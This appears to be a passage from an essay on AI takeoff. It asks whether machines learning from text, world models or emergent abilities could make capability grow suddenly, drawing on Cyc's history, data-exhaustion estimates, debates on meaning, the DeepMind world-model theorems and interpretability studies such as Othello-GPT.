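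How much acceleration this brings depends on the shape of $\ell$, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a team hand-codes 100,000 facts a year, while a year of reading adds 20% to whatever the system already knows. A system with 50,000 facts would gain only 10,000 a year by reading, so the team keeps typing. After five years it has 500,000 facts, the two methods are equally fast, and the team lets the system read instead. From then on

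$$\frac{dK}{dt} = 0.2K, \qquad K(t) = 500{,}000\, e^{0.2t},$$

and knowledge doubles every $(\ln 2)/0.2 \approx 3.5$ years. The system gains 100,000 facts a year just before the crossover and 100,000 a year just after it, so there is no jump. It needs about 26 more years to reach 100 million facts.

Now suppose that the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to knowledge, so that a system with twice as many facts adds 40% a year instead of 20%. The first doubling after the crossover then takes 2.5 years, the second 1.25 and the third about 0.6. This system reaches 100 million facts in just under five years.

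Lenat liked to say that the more you know, the faster you can learn. That is true of both invented systems, though only one has a shrinking doubling time. He and Feigenbaum gave no equation for their reading curve, so their argument supports growth that is at least exponential over some range but doesn't show that it would be faster than exponential. Either kind of growth also ends at the frontier. If $F$ is 100 million facts, reading can't take either system past that number. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that nobody would know whether the discovery curve bends up or down beyond $F$ until a program got there.

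### What became of Cyc

Lenat had started the hand-coding in 1984 in a project called Cyc, short for "encyclopedia". His team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence. They entered the stated facts, but cared more about what each writer had assumed the reader already knew. For example, they would record from a sentence about using coke to turn ore into metal that coke and ore must each be worth less than metal.

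Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a knowledge base of under a million "frames", or concepts with their attributes, would significantly improve performance. They expected building it to take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and a decade. They cited three rough counts, all near a million. Cyc's own was 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each. Another came from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who supposed that a person stores four long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood. That makes 800,000 over the 200,000 hours Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed for growing up. They expected a second decade, spent mostly on learning through language, to produce a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. Of all their claims, they were least confident in this timetable.

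Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, was more definite. Cyc had about half a million entries, and he expected it to have about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, it would become more efficient for the system to learn mostly on its own and from online texts. He jokingly dated the crossover to 1 September 1994. He had some reason for optimism, since each new fact was taking less work to enter as Cyc acquired more of the basic concepts.

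By the following year the project had taken a person-century of work. *CYC* (1995), Lenat's own account of its progress, reports about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-made axioms, with most of the effort still going into codifying knowledge. No one else had solved the problem by 2007, either. *Learning by Reading* (Barker, Agashe and colleagues, 2007) describes a prototype that combined the efforts of language researchers and knowledge-representation researchers. It describes a system that could read freely about a topic and reason about it as a traditional goal of the field, but reports that existing methods could extract only "a limited form of meaning" from sentences.

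Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how a company called Lucid used it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request in ordinary English and get a chain of logical reasoning for each patient selected. But Lucid had to add new information to the knowledge base for this job, as one would expect if Cyc were an expert system rather than a machine that had learned to read.

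In *Cyc*, a history of the project, Yuxi Liu concludes that it never showed any evidence of general intelligence. The final totals come from a passage by Liu reproduced in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025).

| | Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 estimate | Cyc, by Liu's count |
|---|---|---|
| Size | under 1 million frames | about 30 million assertions |
| Work | about 200 person-years | 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | $200 million |
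| Time | about a decade | 40 years |

Cyc's planned and final sizes are hard to compare because a frame bundles several assertions. If a frame holds 30 assertions, Cyc ended up about as large as Lenat and Feigenbaum had planned, but short of the 50 million entries that Lenat later expected by 1994. The company behind Cyc was secretive, and outsiders have seen little of what the system could do. But a working crossover would have been hard to hide for 30 years, because Cyc would have started to grow faster than people could type in entries.

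The failure is strong evidence against the claim that enough hand-written facts will set off rapid learning from text. It is much weaker evidence against the underlying idea that broad knowledge makes learning faster, and some researchers still want the knowledge base. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of more than 30, states that the goal of a comprehensive resource reminiscent of Cyc persists in AI.

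### The content overhang

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom revived the idea of a burst of learning from text, but without the hand-coding. He pointed out that civilisation has already produced an enormous amount of material, which a machine could absorb as soon as it read well enough. As *Superintelligence 6* summarises the point, a smart AI might quickly read the whole internet and so become much better. This unexploited text is a content overhang, which in terms of his growth equation would make the system temporarily very easy to improve.

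The size of the overhang depends on how much a system has left to read when it learns to read well. A participant in the 2014 discussion of the chapter doubted that much would be left, because a human-level system that could read very fast would probably have read most of the internet already, while it was less intelligent and still learning to read. The same participant made a similar argument about hardware: a project would probably have bought plenty of cheap and useful computers before it reached human level. Both arguments rely on the idea that developers use whatever helps as soon as it helps, so a large unused resource is unlikely to remain when the system becomes intelligent.

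Another participant suggested getting around this problem by supposing that systems below human level might not be able to read at all, because the right method does nothing until it is complete and then works suddenly. In that case the whole library would still be unread. But the same participant added that someone would then have to explain why the ability to read appears suddenly, and the existence of a large library doesn't explain that. Other commenters thought that reading gives only theoretical knowledge, which can't replace practice and setbacks, or that an overhang is in any case a one-time gain.

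An overhang produces only a one-time jump in capability, which matters for takeoff. A system that reads everything in a week improves sharply, then returns to whatever pace it can sustain without new books. In the earlier table of growth patterns, this is a discontinuity rather than an accelerating rate. The jump could still be dangerous or valuable if it took the system past the point where it could do AI research on its own.

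### How language models learned to read

The development of language models has since tested both forecasts. During training, a model is given part of a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to make the correct token more probable. At first the model's predictions are useless. It then learns which words are common, later which words go together, and eventually much of the grammar and many facts.

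This avoids the problem that Lenat and Feigenbaum described. A person who understands one sentence in a hundred gives up on the book, but a network can make billions of poor attempts at reading. Each attempt takes little computation and makes the network slightly better, so nobody has to enter common knowledge by hand.

Lenat had a good reason to think that such a stage was unavoidable. In his 1995 article he listed facts that are too obvious for anyone to print, even in children's books. For example, people eat only while they are awake, and a person's nose is usually visible while the heart is not. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. He underestimated how much unstated facts affect what people write. Hardly anyone writes that eating requires being awake, but in many stories people wake up before they have breakfast, and a model that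 has learned this pattern will predict the next word better. Some facts affect text only slightly, which may be why GPT-3.5 did not reliably apply the fact that people can see through a transparent bag.

The objection to Bostrom's overhang fits this history well. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on text from about 8 million web pages and GPT-3 in 2020 on 300 billion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens. The models' reading ability improved as they trained on more text, and no model learned to read well while most of the internet was still left for it to learn from.

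The pace of learning also differs from the curve that Lenat and Feigenbaum drew. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured how a model's prediction error depends on the amount of text. For a very large network, their formula reduces to

$$L(D) = E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $E$ is the error that no amount of text would remove, and $B$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. They put $\beta$ at about 0.3. Doubling the text then removes about a fifth of the avoidable error, and halving that error takes ten times as much text. Each additional page therefore helps less than the one before. Training sets grew exponentially because companies spent more on chips and data, not because the models read faster as they learned more.

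That is fairly strong evidence against a self-accelerating reading curve, but prediction error is not the same as capability. A small improvement in accuracy on each step of a long task, such as from 90% to 95%, makes the whole task succeed much more often. Lenat's principle does hold, however, for a trained model in use. The model can answer questions about an unfamiliar manual as soon as someone pastes it into the input. This works only because the model already knows the language and most of the background needed to understand the manual, which an untrained network does not.

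### How much text remains

Even a system that reads perfectly will eventually run out of text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later updated), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues compared the growth of training sets with the total stock of public text written by people. If trends continue, they expect models to train on roughly the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. The date is slightly earlier if developers overtrain their models, which means training a smaller network on more text than is ideal for its size so that the model is cheaper to run.

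The research institute Epoch AI estimates the usable stock of text at around 300 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be several times larger or smaller. A person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need more than a million years to read it all. But a training set that started at Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens and grew by a factor of 2.5 each year would use all of it in a little over three years.

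This limit differs from Lenat and Feigenbaum's frontier. Much of what people write repeats what others have written, so a system could learn nearly everything humanity knows long before it had read every page. It could also read every page and still miss a lot, because it learns so little from each. Children speak fluently by their early teens, after hearing or reading perhaps 100 million words, less than a hundred-thousandth of Llama 3's training text, which suggests how much the system might be missing.

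If researchers found a way for machines to learn from text as efficiently as a child does, machines could suddenly learn much more from the existing library. This seems to be the best surviving version of the content overhang. The earlier objection is weaker against it, because developers can use all the available text before their systems have learned everything it could teach. Still, the comparison with children is loose. As Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves noted, evolution has prepared a newborn's brain for learning about the world, and its senses deliver information already sorted into edges, shapes and motion. Children also learn by looking at things and handling them, which the word count leaves out.

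Villalobos and colleagues discuss three ways round the shortage: better data efficiency, transfer from subjects where data are plentiful, and synthetic data, which models generate for later models to train on. Generating a thousand paraphrases of an encyclopedia adds no new observations. But if a model writes a thousand attempted proofs and a program checks them and keeps the ten that work, those ten may contain mathematics that was not in the training text. Lenat and Feigenbaum would have called this discovery rather than reading. Its speed depends on how quickly something outside the model can check the attempts.

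### Whether text conveys meaning

So far "reading" has meant learning to answer correctly. Many philosophers and linguists deny that a system can get meaning from text alone. If they are right, and if meaning matters to capability, a machine that only reads will stop improving well short of the frontier.

An early version of this worry appeared in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), a reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith. He compared their plan with formal logic and with an alternative he called "embedded computation" on a dozen questions, such as whether meaning depends on how people use a symbol in context, and whether a system has to take part in the world it represents. On his account, Lenat and Feigenbaum answered no to both. He also asked whether Cyc's symbols would mean anything to Cyc itself, or only to the people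 who read them, like the words in a book. He suggested that Lenat and Feigenbaum might do better to forget intelligence and build an enormous hypertext library, in which Cyc would help people find related articles.

Lenat and Feigenbaum had supplied some material for this objection. They observed that almost every sentence in a newspaper contains metaphors, and that these eventually rest on bodily ideas such as up, down, pain, cold and taste. For example, a court "dismantles" a company's protection and "pushes" it to the "brink". They planned to describe perception, motion and emotion in enough detail for a system without a body to reason about people who have them. Smith thought that such descriptions could not replace taking part in the world.

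If Smith was right, Cyc could never have reached a crossover, because more entries would only have made it a bigger reference book. Cyc's failure fits his view, but language models learned a great deal from text without having bodies either. Cyc's lack of contact with the world therefore can't be the whole explanation. The method of learning must have mattered too, perhaps more.

#### The octopus

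The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar objection to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things outside language that speakers use expressions to convey. They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn this relation, because its training data contains the expressions but not the intents.

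In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply that it's a great idea, because similar messages got that reply before. Later, a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" with actual bears or sticks, and they think it would have nothing useful to offer.

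Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, and its replies would not have helped anyone. Current models give sensible advice when asked the same thing. Bender and Koller can reply that people have written a lot about bears and sticks, whereas the octopus overheard only two islanders. But this concession weakens their argument as a forecast of capability, because it makes the octopus's failure depend partly on how little it had heard. The models' better advice does not refute their claim about meaning, which follows from a definition that puts meaning outside the text. However, that claim has no consequences for how fast capabilities grow unless a system's behaviour depends on meaning as they define it.

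#### Conceptual role

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), reject the definition. They hold that a word's meaning comes largely from its conceptual role, which is how the concept relates to other concepts in a system's internal states. Many meaningful terms refer to nothing. No perpetual motion machine has ever existed, yet a person who knows the term can explain why one would be useful and why physicists say it is impossible. On this view, a language model can have much of what we mean by meaning if its internal states relate to each other in the right way.

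A system can learn a lot from relations alone. Suppose it reads a table of the straight-line distances between 100 towns on a flat plain, with meaningless codes for names. From these $100 \times 99 / 2 = 4{,}950$ distances, it can reconstruct the whole map and answer new questions, such as which towns lie close to the straight road between two others. It cannot work out how the map fits onto the land, because the distances would be the same if someone rotated the map, slid it sideways or flipped it over. But if someone shows the system where three towns that are not in a line are, it can work out the locations of the other 97.

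If language is like this, a system needs contact with the world for some purposes, but only a little. It could learn the structure by reading, as fast as its chips allow, and then connect that structure to the world with a small number of observations. This view is the most favourable to fast growth. But not every subject is like the map. A thorough description of how to ride a bicycle leaves out the timing and force of each correction, and a small number of examples won't supply them.

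In Marconi's terms, conceptual role gives a system inferential competence, but not necessarily the referential competence it needs to recognise things. How much this gap slows capability growth depends on the task, since a robot that repairs bridges has to recognise a cable, but a program that checks an engineer's calculations may never have to.

#### Reference

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen take up the narrower question of whether a model's use of "elm" can be about elms when the model has only read text and has never encountered a tree. They draw on a tradition in philosophy that explains reference by a word's history rather than by what goes on in the speaker's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he had it from a community in which some people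 could. Putnam also imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail doesn't depict Churchill, since the ant has no connection with him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models are in Putnam's position rather than the ant's, because their training text comes from people who used the words to talk about real things.

A critic could reply that Putnam intended to use "elm" as other people do, and that a model may have no such intentions. But whichever side is right makes little difference to how fast capabilities grow. If a model inherits reference from its training text, it does so immediately and without further work, so reference cannot be what slows its progress. Inheriting reference doesn't make the model more capable either, just as being able to refer to elms didn't enable Putnam to identify one.

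### Learning at the pace of the world

If Smith, Bender and Koller are right, and the meaning that matters for capability needs contact with things, then reading faster would not help much. A system would have to learn by watching and acting. Lenat described such an approach in 1989 as the alternative to his own. Its builders would work out what evolution has wired into infants, reproduce it in a machine with a suitable body, and let the machine bump into walls, play and go to kindergarten. He expected this upbringing to take years.

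A machine doesn't have to take as long as a child, though, because machines can share what they learn. In one year, a thousand robots that pool their records get a thousand years' worth of experience, and each new robot can start with all of it. Pooling can't shorten a process that is slow in itself, such as the wear on a cable over ten winters or a long medical trial. So a need for contact with the world would slow learning by very different amounts in different subjects, and most where each observation has to wait for the one before it.

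Software is at the other extreme. Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn some meaning if its training data included more than bare text, and they mention programs that come with tests of what the code should do. A model that writes a function, runs it and sees the test fail has direct evidence of what its code does, and this may take less than a second. Developers now train models this way on a large scale. This exception is important for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, since much of AI research consists of writing and running code. But training a large network still takes weeks or months, so parts of that research are much slower than running a test.

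The argument about text therefore gives less reason to expect a low ceiling than it did in 1991 or 2020, and less reason to expect a sudden burst when machines learn to read. Much depends on what a model does with the text. A system that works out the map from the distances can answer questions nobody has asked before, but one that has only stored the 4,950 distances will fail when a question needs something that isn't in the table.

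## Whether broad competence requires a model of the world

Two theorems from researchers at Google DeepMind show that any system that performs well enough on a wide enough range of tasks must hold the information that a model of its environment would contain, however its engineers trained it. On this view, a broad rise in capability brings at least a thin kind of functional understanding with it. The theorems bear on an objection a critic could raise, that current AI will stop progressing because it has many answers and shortcuts but no inner map, like the system that only stores the distances between towns.

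Researchers disagree about what counts as a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds the term applied to video generators, learned simulators and several kinds of predictor, and notes that a useful world model need not capture everything about an environment. The two theorems each use a different, narrower definition.

### Coping with changed conditions

People with a fever often have an infection. This correlation helps a doctor guess who is infected, but it doesn't show whether lowering the fever would cure the infection. A causal model represents which variables affect which others, so it can be used to predict the effects of interventions like this. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked whether an agent has to learn such a model to cope with changed conditions.

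Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a score. The environment may then change. For example, a variable may be fixed at some value or shifted by some amount. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. Its regret is the difference between the best possible expected score and its own. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has no regret under every such change and every random mixture of changes, its decisions alone determine the causal model of everything that affects the score. The only exceptions are environments with finely tuned parameters. If the agent's regret is small, its decisions determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

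The proof works by finding the mixtures of changes at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In a simplified case, a doctor has to decide whether to give a drug to a patient who comes from ward A with probability $q$ and otherwise from ward B. The drug does one unit of harm in ward B and an unknown amount of good, $x$, in ward A, so giving it is worthwhile if $qx > 1 - q$. If a doctor who never errs starts giving the drug when $q$ reaches $0.2$, an observer who has never seen a patient can infer from this switch that $x = 0.8/0.2 = 4$.

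Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any such change, and for any other score that depends on the same variables. They conclude that robust control requires "understanding", by which they mean a causal model of the system.

The result has two large restrictions. The agent's decision cannot affect the environment, which rules out most of what we would call acting, although Richens and Everitt expect the proof can be extended. The agent must also do well under changes to every variable, a standard that no real system is known to meet. The theorem also does not guarantee that training will produce a causal model. If the training data fit "fever causes infection" as well as they fit "infection causes fever", no agent can learn which is true, so none can reliably handle changes where the difference matters.

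### Choosing between goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act repeatedly and change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states. Each action moves it to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action, and these probabilities never change. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other, always sees which state the environment is in, and does not choose its actions at random.

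A goal is a state to reach or an action to take now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a chain, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger. They can also be alternatives, where completing either one is enough. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in its longest chain. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Because $\delta$ measures failure relative to what is achievable, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ may still fail most of the time at nearly impossible goals.

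Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability $p$, after which the door swings shut. We want to find $p$ from the robot's choices, without watching the door. We give the robot a goal with two alternatives: press a green button and then open the door at most $k$ times in ten pushes, or press a red button and then open it more than $k$ times. The button shows which alternative the robot has chosen. When $k$ is 10, it should press green, because it is certain to open the door at most ten times in ten pushes. As we lower $k$, the green alternative becomes less likely to succeed, and at some point the robot should switch to red.

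If $p = 0.3$, the chance of at most two openings is 0.38 and the chance of at most three is 0.65. The best robot therefore presses red at $k = 2$ and green at $k = 3$, and we estimate $p$ as $3/10$. A robot with $\delta = 0.1$ has to switch at the same point, because pressing the wrong button at either value would reduce its chance of success by far more than a tenth of the achievable level. A robot with $\delta = 0.5$ is allowed a larger loss, so it might first press green at 2, 3 or 4, and our estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

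Richens and colleagues prove that this method works for every transition in every such environment. The estimate $\hat{p}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The table gives the largest possible error for four agents.

| Goal depth $n$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | True probability $p$ | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
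| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.015 |

At depth 3 the bound is useless, because no estimate between 0 and 1 can be further than 0.5 from a true probability of 0.5. At depth 101 the agent's choices determine the probability to within 0.075. An agent with only a tenth of the best achievable success rate must have a model just as accurate if it maintains that rate up to depth 1,001. But the last row shows that when an event happens once in a hundred attempts, the permitted error is larger than the probability itself, so a competent agent could behave as if the event never happened.

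An agent that pursues only one-step goals doesn't need a model of the world. If the goal is for a door to be open after a single action, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to open it. It will push the door rather than kick it whether pushing has a 90% chance of working and kicking 20%, or pushing 51% and kicking 50%, so its choice doesn't reveal either probability. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly. A system that answers exam questions one at a time is arguably more like this agent than like the robot, so high exam scores are weaker evidence of a world model than success at long tasks of the kind METR uses.

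Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's standard. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Although the environment was very small, the result makes the theorem more relevant to real systems, which also do well on average but fail badly at some tasks.

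### What the theorems leave open

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random and see only part of the environment, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. For agents that see everything and do not randomise, the paper also gives a proof that uses much simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, and in which the error shrinks faster as depth increases.

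The extension implies that even an agent that sees nothing must "know" the transition probabilities if it meets the standard, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. This happens because the goals refer to the real states, whether or not the agent can see them, and have no deadline. After the first button press, a blind agent can wander at random and still do as well as any other, so the only skill it needs is judging which alternative is more likely. Cifuentes warns that the result might be false if agents were penalized for slowness.

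A critic can object that the goals in the proofs are close to bets on transition probabilities, and that an agent that reliably wins such bets knows the probabilities almost by definition. People rarely want a robot to pursue goals like these, such as opening a door exactly three times in ten. Richens and colleagues can reply that ordinary tasks contain similar choices. Their example is a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine itself or find an engineer, and has to judge which is more likely to work. This reply seems right for many long tasks, but it supports only the claim that the agent needs a model of the parts of the world that affect those choices.

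The theorems also show only that an agent's choices contain a model, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they do not show that the agent uses it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up every reply in an enormous table. A similar table of actions for every goal would meet the 2025 theorem's standard, but it would contain a world model only in the sense that one could be derived from it, as a map can be derived from a table of distances. No one could build such a table, because by Cifuentes's count an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has on the order of $2^{2^{100}}$ goals even at depth 1. A real system that handled them all would have to work out its actions from something much smaller. But the proof needs only a small set of goals for each transition, and a system could memorise its actions for those.

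Neither theorem limits how long an agent can take to become competent. An agent that meets the standard will contain a model whether it took a week or a century. People who expect fast growth can therefore argue that a world model isn't a requirement to meet separately, since any training that produces broad competence will also produce the model. Richens and colleagues suggest this could even lead to a burst of new abilities, because learning a modest set of simple tasks could, in principle, give a system enough knowledge to do any other task in the same environment.

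A sceptic can reply that if broad competence requires an accurate model, then reaching it is at least as hard as learning the model, a point Richens and colleagues also make. Some parts of the world may be too complex or unpredictable to model in advance. An agent has to learn about those as it goes, no faster than its environment responds. Both readings of the argument are valid, and they differ only over how hard the model is to learn. Both rule out a system that becomes broadly competent at long tasks while remaining ignorant of how its environment works.

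### Inside trained networks

Researchers can also look for world models directly by examining what happens inside a network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) sorts the findings into three levels of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. State-of-the-world understanding represents facts by connecting things with each other, and tracks those facts as they change. Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with the rule that unifies them. All three are forms of functional understanding, and each should let a system handle more new cases than the one before.

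#### Concepts

A network represents a concept as a "feature", a direction in the space of its internal activity. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present in the input, which suggests that it stood for that bridge rather than for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore influenced what the model wrote.

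A system that understands a concept should also be able to apply its definition. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, tested this with concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. The researchers then asked them to recognise, write and edit examples. Even when models had just defined a concept correctly, they misclassified more than a quarter of the examples, compared with half for random guessing. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

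A person who could explain the scheme that well would rarely make this mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people can mislead when given to models, because a correct definition from a model is weaker evidence of what else it can do than one from a person. The models they tested are now old, so the error rates do not describe current systems. But the result shows that a model can learn to define a concept and to apply it as partly separate skills.

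#### A changing board

The classic evidence for the second level is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds each square. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the model learned to suggest legal moves. It still did so when Li and colleagues left out of the training data every game that began with a particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games.

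To find out how, Li and colleagues trained a second network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. Its error rate fell as low as 1.7%. A sceptic could object that the probe was complex enough to have computed the board state itself. Simpler probes, which can only detect a feature that lies along a single direction in the activity, did badly at first. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that these probes could read the board almost perfectly when the labels "black" and "white" were replaced with "mine" and "yours".

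Both teams then altered the internal board, for example by changing the colour of a disc, and the network produced moves that were legal only in the altered position. This shows that the network was using its representation, which goes beyond what the DeepMind theorems prove. It is weaker evidence in another respect, because Richens and colleagues use "world model" only for something that predicts how states change, and a record of the current board does not do that by itself.

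The network also represented only as much of the board as its task required. A version trained on random games relied on the squares that made a move legal, while one trained on championship games used much more of the board. Beckmann and Queloz report that later work found similar internal boards in newer and larger language models, so the result was not limited to one network. But they caution that Othello is a closed game with 64 squares, and that the network seemed to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game. Nanda and colleagues suspected that simpler rules of thumb took less computation once few moves remained.

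#### Orbits without gravity

The third level is harder to find. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits accurately, and Isaac Newton later found the law of force that explains them and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network could also go from predicting orbits to finding the law behind them. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the positions of planets, using 10 million sequences and 20 billion tokens. It predicted unseen orbits very well.

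Vafa and colleagues then applied what they call an inductive bias probe, which gives a trained network a small new problem and examines how it extends the answer to other cases. A network that relied on Newtonian mechanics would base its answers on the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies, but this one mostly did not. When they trained it further to predict forces and searched for a formula that matched its output, they found one quite unlike Newton's law, and the formula changed with the set of simulated solar systems. The network behaved as if it had learned a collection of shortcuts for orbits.

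This does not contradict the DeepMind theorems. The network took no actions and pursued no goals, and an accurate predictor of the next state already counts as a world model under the 2025 theorem's definition. The network lacked a law that would carry over to other problems. Richens and colleagues similarly note that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

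The failure may also be fixable. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why gravity failed to emerge, and argues that a transformer's inductive biases, its built-in preferences for some patterns over others, guide which world model it learns. If so, changing a network's design could lead it to learn the law that it did not learn from 20 billion tokens, and forecasters should not treat the missing law as a permanent limit. Some small networks find a general rule on their own after a long period of memorising, which researchers call grokking. The orbit experiment is still a good counterexample to the idea that a model always learns the underlying principle when it learns to predict accurately.

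Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a single model contains many kinds of mechanism, from memorised phrases to something like an understood principle, and that the better ones do not replace the worse ones. The useful question is then which mechanism a model uses for a given task.

### Shared models and separate shortcuts

Whether broad competence requires a model of the world affects how fast AI capabilities grow, because improving a shared model helps with every task that uses it, while improving a shortcut helps with only one. If Othello-GPT gets better at tracking flipped discs, it will suggest better moves in every position where those discs matter. If it instead relies on a different rule of thumb for each corner of the board, training has to improve the rules one by one.

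A simple calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that there are $N$ tasks, that each would take $w$ weeks of work to master alone, and that a share $s$ of this work is common to all of them and needs doing only once. The total is

$$E = w\,[\,s + N(1 - s)\,].$$

With 100 tasks of ten weeks each, the total is 1,000 weeks if no work is shared, 109 weeks if 90% is shared, and 10 weeks if all of it is. In the 90% case, unshared work takes up 100 of the 109 weeks. However many tasks there are, sharing 90% of the work makes progress at most ten times faster. Sharing also raises the rate of progress without making it accelerate, unless the tasks it speeds up include AI research itself.

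Shortcuts can nevertheless be faster at first. If a shortcut takes two weeks per task and a shared model takes 60 weeks but then covers every task, shortcuts stay ahead until the thirtieth task. Training that rewards only the current task tends to produce shortcuts, as Othello-GPT's endgame suggests. A forecaster who extrapolates from progress made this way will expect too much, because each new task takes as long as the last.

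Nobody has measured how much of their work current systems share across tasks. The best sign that they share a lot is that one training objective, predicting the next token, produced systems that handle a vast range of tasks, whereas earlier networks usually had to be trained for one. Keller and Eisenmann credit this generalisation with revolutionising the field. They also describe a case in which only some of a system's ability carried over to new questions. GPT-4 matched people on published tests of reasoning about other minds, which were probably in its training data. On new tests that researchers wrote from scratch, it scored above chance but about 10 percentage points below people.

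The Epoch Capabilities Index summarises each AI model's results on many benchmarks fairly well with a single number, which suggests that scores tend to rise together. This could happen because a shared model of the world is improving, or because developers are using more chips and data to improve thousands of separate shortcuts at once. The index can't distinguish between these explanations.

That second possibility weakens the link between understanding and speed. A developer who can automatically generate practice tasks and check the answers can train a model to learn a great many shortcuts. Progress could then be rapid on every task that someone has thought to train for, and much slower on work nobody has anticipated, which includes a good deal of research.

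## Whether sudden gains mark the arrival of understanding

A sudden gain in test scores may be a sign that a machine has begun to understand something, but it can also have causes unrelated to understanding, such as the way examiners mark the answers. A system that replaced thousands of shortcuts with one general rule might improve suddenly, because the rule would cover cases that the shortcuts missed. If sudden gains do mark the arrival of understanding, forecasters should expect capability to grow in jumps, at times that can't be predicted from past scores.

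### Abilities that appear at scale

By 2022 developers knew that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly with more training computation, but some abilities seemed to arrive all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, the scores of GPT-3 versions stayed close to zero until training computation reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and rose sharply beyond that. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern at about $10^{23}$.

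Another of their examples, a test of meaning called Word in Context, gives a model two sentences that share a word, such as "bank", and asks whether the word has the same sense in both. Even the largest GPT-3, released in 2020, did no better than guessing when given one example. Its developers suggested that its basic design might be to blame. Google's PaLM kept that design, and in 2022 its largest version scored above chance with about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3. GPT-3's failure therefore did not show that models of this design could never tell word senses apart.

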